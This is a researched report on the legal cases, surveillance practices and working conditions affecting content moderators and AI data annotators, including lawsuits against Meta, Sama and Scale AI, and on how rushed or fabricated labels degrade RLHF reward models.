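In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in this case and Motaung's, finding that the employment court was entitled to hear them. Three months later the moderators' lawyers filed the psychiatric diagnoses described earlier. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a further ruling in both cases, which delayed the trial again, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026).

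Both cases were still unresolved that November, when the Kenyan campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) reports the group's complaint that workers are left to pursue a contractor while another company benefits (*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided after a trial whether Meta was his employer or owes him anything.

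If the moderators win, the precedent could make technology companies liable for wrongdoing at their contractors' sites. TIME reports that supporters expect this to protect workers in Kenya's growing data-labelling industry, while opponents fear that foreign companies would move the jobs elsewhere. Both could be right, because a company might improve conditions at its existing sites but open its next one in a country where workers can't sue it.

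### Kenya's bill on outsourcing firms

*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya's government and technology companies since 2023, many of them under agreements that the public cannot see. Those described in the investigation's Italian version, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), mostly concern matters such as cloud computing and advice to farmers. They show a close relationship between the government and the companies, but not that the companies discussed moderators' lawsuits at those meetings.

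According to TIME's report *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, President William Ruto told an audience including Sama's representatives in December 2024 that the company had come to him about its legal trouble. He claimed that the government had changed the law and promised that "nobody will take you to court again".

He had not changed it. Two days later he signed a Business Laws (Amendment) Act, but EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes changes to the law on banking, standards and special economic zones. The clauses on outsourcing are in a different bill with the same name, Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024, which was still at an early stage.

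The wording of that bill, in Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), does not match Ruto's promise either. It would add a section 5A to the Employment Act with two duties for outsourcing firms:

- **Tools.** The firm must make sure that its employees have the equipment they need, even if another company owns it.
- **Claims.** The firm must "be responsible for any claim" that an employee raises about the contract of service. It can't defend itself by arguing that somebody else benefited from the work.

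A bill proposed in Kenya would make outsourcing firms such as Sama liable for employee claims, so Sama would be easier to sue. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill this way and quotes a lawyer's concern that the liability could discourage outsourcing companies from operating in Kenya.

Critics are more worried about the effect on clients. The Italian version of the investigation concludes that the changes in effect free Meta, and any other company that outsources work to Kenya, from legal responsibility. No clause in the bill bars a claim against a client or makes the vendor solely responsible, but Meta could argue that parliament considered who should be responsible for outsourced workers and chose the vendor. The duty on tools would help Meta's argument, because the moderators' case relies partly on Meta's ownership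 of the software.

That argument would be weaker against Motaung's claims under Kenya's constitution, such as those about dignity and freedom of association, because they do not depend only on his employment contract. The bill also has no clause on lawsuits already under way, and courts usually presume that a new law does not remove existing rights.

The bill's new definition of an employee could help workers because it includes people who work remotely "within a business process outsourcing arrangement". Read broadly, this might cover an annotator who labels images at home and whose contract calls them a freelancer. In July 2026 the National Assembly's majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, said that the change would fully recognise remote workers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). But the bill, much like the existing Act, defines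 an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and a platform could argue that it has never signed one.

Tech workers who challenged the bill in court alleged that Meta and Sama had lobbied for it after losing the 2024 appeal. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies threatened to withdraw investment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. The bill's sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said industry had asked for the changes to make Kenya more attractive to investors, Kenyans.co.ke reports. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge as premature, according to The Star's *Court declines to halt controversial Business Laws Bill* (2026).

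The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. According to the Italian version of the investigation, parliament approved the changes in August 2026. In late November, however, the monitoring site Mzalendo listed neither that vote nor the president's assent, though its entry may be out of date. The bill is not law without assent, and any version parliament approved in August 2026 could differ from the 2024 wording.

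If vendors alone become liable, an injured reviewer could win a lawsuit and still not get paid. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies after Meta ended a contract (Nzomo, 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*). A vendor that has just lost its main customer may be unable to pay a large award.

### Facebook's settlement in the United States

Selena Scola worked for a staffing company in California, moderating Facebook posts. She sued Facebook in 2018 after developing PTSD, and other moderators joined the case. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle the case for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a California court later approved the deal.

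The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida, nearly all of whom worked for vendors. The average was about $4,600 each before lawyers' fees, but everyone was entitled to at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosed condition could claim more, up to $50,000 in the most serious cases. Facebook also promised to make its vendors offer regular sessions with licensed counsellors, and to provide tools that muted sound and showed videos in black and white. In later experiments, greyscale images were no less upsetting than colour ones, so the counselling may have been the more valuable promise.

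The moderators had a legal reason to sue the client instead of the vendor. In most US states, an employee injured at work receives insurance benefits regardless of fault, but in return usually can't sue the employer for negligence. This restriction doesn't protect the employer's client. In California, however, a company that hires a contractor is generally not liable for injuries to the contractor's employees. One exception applies if the company kept control over how those employees worked and used it in a way that contributed to the injury.

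Facebook settled Scola's case before a judge decided whether its review software and rules amounted to that kind of control. Other moderators can cite the settlement as a sign that Facebook saw some risk in going to trial, but not as a precedent.

### The Spanish judgment

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that the psychiatric illness for which a moderator had taken sick leave was an accident at work. The authorities had recorded it as an ordinary illness. The moderator had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for a subsidiary of TELUS.

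In Spanish law, an "accident at work" can be an illness. The law lists occupational diseases, each tied to particular jobs. An illness outside the list can be treated as an accident at work only if the work was its exclusive cause. The court found that this was true of the moderator's illness.

The ruling entitled him to more sick pay. In Spain, an employee off work after an accident at work generally receives 75 per cent of their reference pay from the next day. For an ordinary illness, the legal minimum is nothing for the first three days and 60 per cent from the fourth to the twentieth. The court did not have to decide whether anybody had been negligent, so its first-instance judgment can be cited to show that moderation can cause a psychiatric illness, but not that TELUS or Meta broke a duty of care. A moderator would have to bring a separate claim to prove that.

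### Claims by AI annotators in the United States

Lawsuits by people who train AI models are more recent, and many concern pay. In December 2024 a former worker sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had misclassified people on its Outlier platform as contractors and underpaid them. Another worker sued on similar grounds the next month. In May 2025 an annotator sued Surge AI, which recruits through a site called DataAnnotation, making much the same claims.

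California law favours the workers on this point. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can prove three things:

1. The worker is free from the company's control.
2. The work is outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker has an independent trade of the same kind.

A data-labelling company would find it very hard to prove that labelling data is outside its usual business. An AI developer might argue that its business is selling a chatbot and that labelling is a separate service, although it could hardly build the chatbot without labelling.

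In January 2025, six workers sued Scale AI in federal court, alleging that red-teaming and other disturbing tasks had caused them psychological harm and that the company had not provided adequate safeguards. This lawsuit is the closest to the Facebook case. Scale AI says it complies with the law, and points to its warnings and its rule that workers can stop a task.

Winning employee status could complicate a negligence claim, because employees usually can't bring one against their employer. California makes an exception if the employer failed to insure them against injuries at work. A company that regarded its annotators as contractors may well not have bought this insurance, in which case they might be able to claim both unpaid wages and damages.

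By mid-2025 no court had ruled on whether the annotators in these cases were employees or whether the work had injured them. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale AI's compliance with federal pay rules but dropped the matter in May 2025 without publishing any finding against the company, a decision that does not bind the courts.

### The new convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers pay, safety and health, social security, management by algorithm and the classification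 of workers.

The convention binds only states that ratify it. According to eTrade for all, those states must then implement it through national law, collective agreements or other measures. Governments would have to take steps to ensure that platforms classify workers by the work they actually do rather than by the label in their contract. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy, welcomes this and lists data labelling and content moderation among the online work covered. The convention also applies to self-employed people, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so an annotator who lost a misclassification case would still have some protection.

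The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* criticises Article 9 of the ILO convention for leaving much to national interpretation, which could let governments exclude people by how they classify them. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu think the United States is unlikely to ratify the convention. Many of the largest platforms are American, but ratification by Kenya or the Philippines could still help annotators who live there. The EU has its own Platform Work Directive.

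Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* argues that the convention defeats the common defence that a platform is only an intermediary between workers and clients. Coverage depends on whether the app "directs or manages" the worker. This should help freelancers on Outlier or Remotasks. It may not help the Nairobi moderators, who had employment contracts and worked in Sama's office, unless a court accepted that Meta's software managed them in the same sense.

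Older ILO standards also cover office staff. Since 2022, every ILO member state has had to respect the right to a safe and healthy working environment, even if it has not ratified the relevant conventions. That obligation falls on governments, so a moderator cannot sue Meta or Sama on that basis alone.

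## Monitoring of the reviewers themselves

Vendors that manage reviewers through software can also use it to monitor them. To get paid work, reviewers at home may have to scan their passport and face, share their screen and let the platform log what they click and type. Vendors say they do this to catch fraud, pay people accurately and keep clients' data secure. That data can include chatbot users' private conversations, so reviewers give up some privacy partly to protect those users.

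### What vendors collect

Most of the evidence concerns Outlier, Scale AI's platform for specialists. According to Scale AI's privacy policy for contributors, which took effect in September 2025, people who sign up may have to prove their identity and location. Scale AI and service providers such as Persona, an identity verification company, collect images of their ID, along with selfies, video or audio, and may use them to measure the person's face. They repeat this "at regular intervals". Scale AI may keep the face measurements for up to two years after the person last used the service.

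Some projects also record the screen. Outlier workers told The Guardian in April 2026 that a tool called Hubstaff constantly monitored them and could take screenshots of the websites they visited while working. A Scale AI source said the tool was used to ensure accurate pay, not to "actively monitor" anyone.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a more detailed notice that Outlier published on 19 August. On monitored projects, the tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal content. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. It says the tool can't record the webcam or microphone.

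Web trackers are pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to the site's owner or to another company, such as an analytics firm or a social network. According to its policy, Scale AI automatically collects device identifiers and IP addresses, which reveal a person's approximate location. It also shares personal information with advertising networks to market itself on other sites.

### Fraud and account sharing

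Vendors have a problem with people working under someone else's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traces a black market in European accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account from a rich country is valuable to workers in poorer ones. If a task paid $30 an hour in Germany and $8 in Kenya, for example, a worker in Nairobi could rent a German account for $10 an hour and keep $20, more than twice the local rate.

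Account rental matters to chatbot users too, because a person who rents an account may not have signed a confidentiality agreement, and if that person leaks a chat, the vendor will investigate someone else. An identity check addresses this directly, but the vendor's own pay rates create much of the incentive to rent accounts. Paying everyone the same for the same task would remove that part of the incentive. It would also cost more, and people whom the platform had rejected would still want to buy accounts.

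### noyb's complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns a single worker on Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelance workers according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. noyb prepared the cases with DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, and two other organisations.

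Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint covers trackers, biometric checks and unanswered requests for data.

Noyb's Dutch complaint against Scale AI relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026. The recording showed connections to services including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent requests every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report of up to 19 trackers. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.

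A traffic recording is good evidence that a worker's browser contacted a tracker, but it does not show what the recipient did with the data or whether the worker had clicked "accept" on a cookie banner. *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary written by ChatGPT, makes this point and reports that DiPLab's study included about 35 interviews and the browser traffic of 11 workers. Traffic from 11 workers can show that the tracking happened, but not how many of the 900,000 workers it affected.

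EU law generally requires consent before a website places trackers that it doesn't strictly need, even if the company has other grounds for using the data. Scale AI would struggle to argue that a LinkedIn tracker is strictly necessary for freelancers to rank chatbot replies. The Facebook tracker is a little stranger, because Meta is both an Outlier client and a part-owner of Scale AI.

noyb objects that Persona's biometric identity checks are invasive and that workers had to repeat them without explanation. Under the GDPR, facial measurements used to identify someone are special category data, like health details, so legitimate interest alone is not enough, but Scale AI's 2025 policy lists no other legal basis for identity checks. Explicit consent would be doubtful if workers must accept the face scan or lose the job. A real alternative, such as a video call with staff, would make consent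 more credible. The policy mentions an alternative to Persona's check, but only "under certain circumstances".

Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none got an answer. A company normally has one month to reply, or three for complex requests, so even the latest request would have been overdue by the end of August. This allegation is probably the easiest to settle, since Scale AI can produce its replies if it sent any. It may also matter most in practice, because workers who can't see their own files can't find out why an algorithm stopped offering them tasks.

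noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns work. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who slept for eight of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. If the tasks involved disturbing material, such a bonus would reward exactly the kind of exposure that limits on hours are meant to prevent.

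On 28 October Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them, and that the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and make payments accurate. According to Popular AI, the company also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

No regulator has found a breach. Unlike OpenAI, Scale AI has no main base in the EU, so no single authority leads the case. Rijo notes that each worker could therefore complain in their own country, so four authorities may reach different conclusions about the same software.

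### Whether periodic screenshots are lawful

Outlier's screen-monitoring tool is a useful measure to test against the law, although it isn't part of the three grievances. Scale AI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the tool, so the company faces the same three tests as OpenAI would for Project Lily. The European Data Protection Board (2026) restated in its guidelines on web scraping that a company must pass all three.

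The purpose test is easy. Paying people correctly and stopping leaks are legitimate aims. Necessity is harder, and the answer differs for each aim:

| Aim | What a screenshot adds | A less intrusive method |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pay | Whether someone was working during paid time | A log of when each task opened and closed, or a fixed fee per task |
| Stopping account sharing | Very little, since it doesn't show who is typing | An occasional identity check |
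| Catching answers copied from another chatbot | The other chatbot's window | Closer review of a sample of finished work |
| Preventing leaks | A screen recorder or copied file | A remote desktop that blocks copying |

Screenshots seem unnecessary for the first two aims. They are easier to justify for the third, because someone checking finished work can't always tell who or what wrote it. For leaks, a remote desktop would prevent some of the harm that a screenshot only records.

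One screenshot a minute produces about 480 images in an eight-hour day. Under the seven-day rule, Scale AI could hold about 2,400 images of a full-time worker's screen at any time. The company would have to explain why ten screenshots a day at random moments wouldn't deter most cheating, and why the tool needs to capture anything outside the task window.

The third test weighs these aims against the worker's interests. The worker is often at home, on their own computer, so a capture might include a message from their doctor or a photograph of their child. According to Popular AI, automated detections can also lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in serious cases after a single capture. On the other side, the worker starts the tool, knows that it is running and can close private windows first. Deleting captures quickly also helps protect the worker.

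In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000, partly for using similar monitoring software, which took regular screenshots of employees' screens and measured their supposed inactivity. The authority considered this disproportionate. An AI vendor could fairly argue that some Outlier projects involve more confidential material than a property company handles, such as other people's private chats and unreleased products. That argument would not help the vendor if its real aim was to check working hours.

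#### Whether workers can consent

Scale AI's public reply stressed consent, but Popular AI points out that the screen-monitoring notice expressly does not rely on consent. Workers click a browser prompt to share their screens, but Scale AI treats the click only as technical permission.

The notice takes the safer legal position. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators have long advised that employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Freelancers face much the same pressure if one platform provides most of their income. At Outlier, a worker who refuses monitoring keeps the account but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Refusing is a real option for a salaried physicist who does a few tasks at weekends, or for anyone with an equally well-paid unmonitored project, but a worker whose only current project is monitored would earn nothing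 that week.

Because Scale AI relies on legitimate interests, it can't defend the screenshots by saying that workers agreed to them. Workers also have a right to object, and if they do, the company must show compelling reasons to continue.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, adds more specific rules. It covers platforms that organise paid work in the EU with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making, including work done entirely online. Its data rules protect freelancers as well as employees, so an Outlier worker doesn't first have to win an argument about employment status. The main ones would affect a vendor as follows:

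- **Off-limits data.** A platform's automated systems may not process data about workers' private conversations or emotional state, or collect data while they are not working or offering to work. A screenshot that catches a WhatsApp chat is hard to reconcile with this.
- **Biometrics.** Platforms may not identify a worker by comparing their face with a database of many people. They may still compare a selfie with the same person's ID, if the GDPR allows it. Persona's basic check could therefore survive, but searching all contributors' faces for duplicate accounts probably could not.
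- **Human decisions.** A person, not software, must decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must give written reasons if it refuses to pay for work.
- **Transparency.** Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor and which factors influence decisions about them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally can't sue a private company such as Scale AI under the directive, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The GDPR applies in the meantime, and noyb's complaints are based on it.

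Better rules on monitoring may also improve workers' health. A report on workers' data rights from the German foundation FES warns that pervasive surveillance harms motivation, trust and mental health. None of the main surveys of moderators' distress described earlier separated the effect of being watched from the effect of the material they reviewed.

### Leaks of reviewers' data

When a vendor collects more data about its workers, a leak can expose more about them. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some contained clients' confidential instructions. Others listed contractors' names and private email addresses, what some had been paid, and which of them Scale AI suspected of cheating. Scale AI said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

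Monitoring creates new sensitive data, such as the list of suspected cheats. An email address reveals little on its own, but listing it next to the word "cheating" could make its owner lose work at another vendor, even if the suspicion was wrong.

In March 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was among the companies affected by an attack through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including recorded interviews and identity documents. Hackers have an incentive to exaggerate, so their claim is weaker evidence than the Scale AI files, which reporters read themselves. If it is accurate, the harm could last for years, because people cannot change their faces as they would a leaked password.

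### Monitoring reviewers to protect users

Reviewers have leaked users' data before, including pictures that robot vacuums took of people. A vendor that gives thousands of strangers access to intimate chats without trying to check who they are would be failing the users. Some monitoring is therefore justified, and stricter privacy for reviewers can weaken protection for the people whose data they see.

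But monitoring can expose users further. If a reviewer on a monitored project spent four minutes on the piano tuner's message about Huntington's disease, the tool would make about four copies of the message in a system the user has never heard of. A tracker that can replay a work session might copy it again for another company. Monitoring firms may also share what they collect. Researchers at Northeastern University found that workplace monitoring platforms passed workers' email data to as many as six third parties, including Facebook.

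Sama's ban on recording devices in its Nairobi office protected the people in the clips under review without anyone looking at workers' private files. A crowdwork platform has to secure clients' data on computers that workers also use for banking and family photographs. Lending reviewers locked-down laptops for sensitive projects would better protect both them and the people in the data, but the vendor or its client would have to pay for the laptops.

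The case for monitoring also depends on the task. Many Outlier contributors write physics problems or correct code and never see a real user's chat. Scale AI may have other reasons to monitor them, such as protecting a client's trade secrets, but it can't justify those screenshots by citing chatbot users' privacy.

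## How outsourcing affects the accuracy of labels

Vendors say they monitor reviewers partly to protect the quality of the work. Labels can be wrong for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. A random error is a mistake with no consistent direction, such as when a tired rater means to click the left-hand reply and hits the right-hand one. Shared bias is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, for example because most people enjoy flattery. Fabrication means the worker never made the judgment and instead guessed, pasted in a chatbot's answer or chose the worse reply on purpose.

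Random errors partly cancel out if a company collects enough labels, but bias that workers share does not. Fabricated labels can introduce either kind of error, because guesses are random, while ten workers who ask the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes.

### How careless labels weaken a reward model

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's preference labels. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a number, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

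P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. If raters chose reply A over reply B with frequency p, training infers that A's reward exceeds B's by ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose raters who read both replies properly would prefer A 80 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of the labels are random because raters ran out of time. The observed rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the inferred gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The reward model still ranks A above B, so the chatbot still learns to favour replies like A, but more weakly. The company would also need at least twice as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

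The same share of coin flips does more damage when people's real preference is stronger:

| Careful raters who prefer A | Observed with 30% coin flips | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Even if every careful rater rejected B, the coin flips would still give it 15 per cent of the votes, so a direct comparison could never produce a score gap above 1.73. This matters for safety because a reply that explains how to poison someone should score far below one that is merely clumsy, and careless labels make the two harder to tell apart.

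### What voting fixes

A vendor can give the same item to several people and keep the majority answer. On a question with a right answer, such as whether a reply contains a false date, three raters might each be right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three would then be right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority would therefore be right 89.6 per cent of the time, or 94.2 per cent with five such raters.

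Majority voting is an expensive way to correct for careless raters, because the company pays three people for about the accuracy of one careful rater. If a careful rater is right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, a rater who answers 30 per cent of them by coin flip is right only 71 per cent of the time. A majority of three such raters is right 79.6 per cent of the time.

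Majority voting can also hide much of the disagreement about matters of taste, even when no reviewer makes a mistake. If a fifth of people prefer reply B, a majority of three will pick reply A 89.6 per cent of the time, which raises the inferred gap between the replies from 1.39 to 2.15 in log-odds.

A majority vote doesn't correct an error that all the raters share. Suppose a user asks about a business plan, and one reply warns that the plan will probably fail while the other calls it bold and exciting. The warning is more useful, but each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the flattery. A majority of three raters would choose it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. The extra raters make the wrong choice more likely, and their vote would look very reliable to anyone who didn't know the right answer.

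A better remedy is to change what raters are asked to judge. Project Lily does this by telling raters to penalise sycophancy. This depends on correct instructions, because a mistake in them becomes a new bias that every rater shares.

### How consistent raters are

Studies of real raters suggest that much of their error isn't random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without a settled opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, the researchers found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

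Purely random error would not normally shift averages that far. But the changed verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. If inconsistent raters differ from the others in age or background, for example, removing them also changes whose values the labels represent.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on the research platform Prolific compared pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers secretly swapped some of their choices, so that a reply they had rejected appeared as the one they had picked. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Some may have noticed a swap without saying so, and others may have had a real preference when they chose but later forgotten it. The experiment therefore shows that raters are poor at catching errors in their own recorded labels, but it does not show that the labels were arbitrary.

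The participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same material only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would have produced 50 per cent. The material came from a public dataset by Anthropic, whose own researchers had agreed with the original raters about 63 per cent of the time. Two people who each independently match the general view three-quarters of the time will agree with each other 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Labels of that quality are still useful in large numbers if their errors are independent.

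### How working conditions could produce each error

Pay, time limits, training and scoring could each cause all three kinds of error. The table sets out plausible routes, which nobody has measured separately:

| Condition | Random error | Shared bias | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per task | Hurried clicks | Everyone skims, so confident replies win | Pasted AI answers raise hourly earnings |
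| Time limits | Guesses as the timer runs out | Nobody checks facts, so plausible falsehoods pass | Justifications for text the rater hasn't read |
| Thin training | Each rater applies a different standard | Raters fall back on the same shortcut, such as length | Raters ask a chatbot for the answer |
| Unclear scoring | The same reply gets a 3 one day and a 4 the next | Raters copy what they think the checker wants | Raters invent reasons for a safe middle score |

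Workers can have a strong financial incentive to use a chatbot. If a written critique pays $5 and takes 20 minutes, an honest worker earns $15 an hour. A worker who gets a chatbot to write it in four minutes earns $75 an hour until they are caught.

#### The survey of US data workers

The best evidence on these conditions in the United States comes from AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, including TELUS, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and earned a median of $15 an hour.

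About 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the time allowed. Only 14 per cent thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 15 per cent called their training highly effective.

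The survey's headline figure on training, that 87 per cent "regularly" receive tasks they aren't trained for, is less solid. It apparently counts everyone who did not answer "never", and it includes 37 per cent who chose "sometimes", defined as at least once a month. A fairer summary is that 46 per cent had this problem several times a week or more.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* recruited people through social media and worker networks, and its introduction told respondents that the results would support efforts to build worker power. Dissatisfied workers therefore had more reason to take part, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers as a whole. The survey asked people about their working conditions but didn't check their labels, so it can't show how many labels were wrong.

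Time limits could lower accuracy. In the interviews, a TELUS worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was paid for five. Such a worker earns an hourly wage on paper but in effect gets a fixed fee per task, which creates an incentive to rush.

A former Outlier worker described two-hour tasks that paid nothing if the worker failed to make a model misbehave. This is a particularly bad design because testers aren't paid for finding that a model is safe. It gives them a reason to exaggerate minor slips or to spend their time on models they already know how to break.

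### Raters of Google's models

Complaints about time pressure on Google's projects go back several years and involve several vendors. Fortune (2023) reported that an Appen rater who worked on Google's chatbot said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a September 2025 report for which The Guardian interviewed ten people who rated Google's AI for GlobalLogic. One described doing dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each. A worker for another contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the person in charge of Google's rating projects had warned staff to work faster or lose their jobs.

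Until late 2024, Google let raters pass a task on if they lacked the expertise for it. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who knows nothing about medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is polite and well organised, but if the form has only a single overall score, a confident but dangerous answer could get a high score.

According to Android Authority, Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. This eases the concern about training, but evaluation still depends on accurate ratings. If raters miss the model's medical errors, Google's measurements will overstate how safe it is.

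Confident raters can be wrong too. A rater of medical answers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, and called this "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology had concluded in its 2013 guideline that ginkgo extract probably helps, although the evidence was limited. The model may have overstated the case, but a rater who marked the whole suggestion as false would also have been wrong. Only a specialist or someone with time to look it up would have known that.

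Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said in a video interview that managers discouraged this kind of research. Raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini" and finish in five minutes. Asking Gemini to check its own answers is close to useless for catching errors. If it gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, such as 1932, it will probably confirm that date to every rater who asks. This is one worker's account, but if it is accurate, the raters were following instructions, and it would be unfair to accuse them of cheating.

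### Workers who submit AI output

Most companies forbid raters to use AI, and researchers have tried since 2023 to find out how many use it anyway. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT, and estimated that AI had produced 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries they received. They chose the task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure is not an estimate for crowdwork in general.

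*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, again found AI use in about a third of summaries. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to different versions of the task. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6 per cent. Asking people directly not to use AI, combined with either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste, cut the rate to about 16 per cent.

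The AI summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40 against 31 per cent), but they were also much more alike. AI help might improve the work for a company that wants good summaries, but the similarity makes it unsuitable for finding out what different people think.

More recent measurements differ widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This counts researchers who saw at least one case, so it is weak evidence of what share of answers were AI-generated. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

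The most direct evidence points to a much lower rate. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 tasks they had submitted since December 2022. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. About two-thirds of the workers had used it at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions.

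This method avoids guessing from the text who wrote it. However, the workers had volunteered their histories, and the study had no data on their use of other chatbots, which most of them also used. The study covered everything they did on Prolific, including short surveys where ChatGPT would hardly save time. The 1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the earlier figure of a third, and the rate for AI training work is probably somewhere in between. Clicking on the better of two replies takes a second, so a lazy rater has little reason to use a chatbot. Writing a long critique or a scoring checklist is much more like summarising an abstract.

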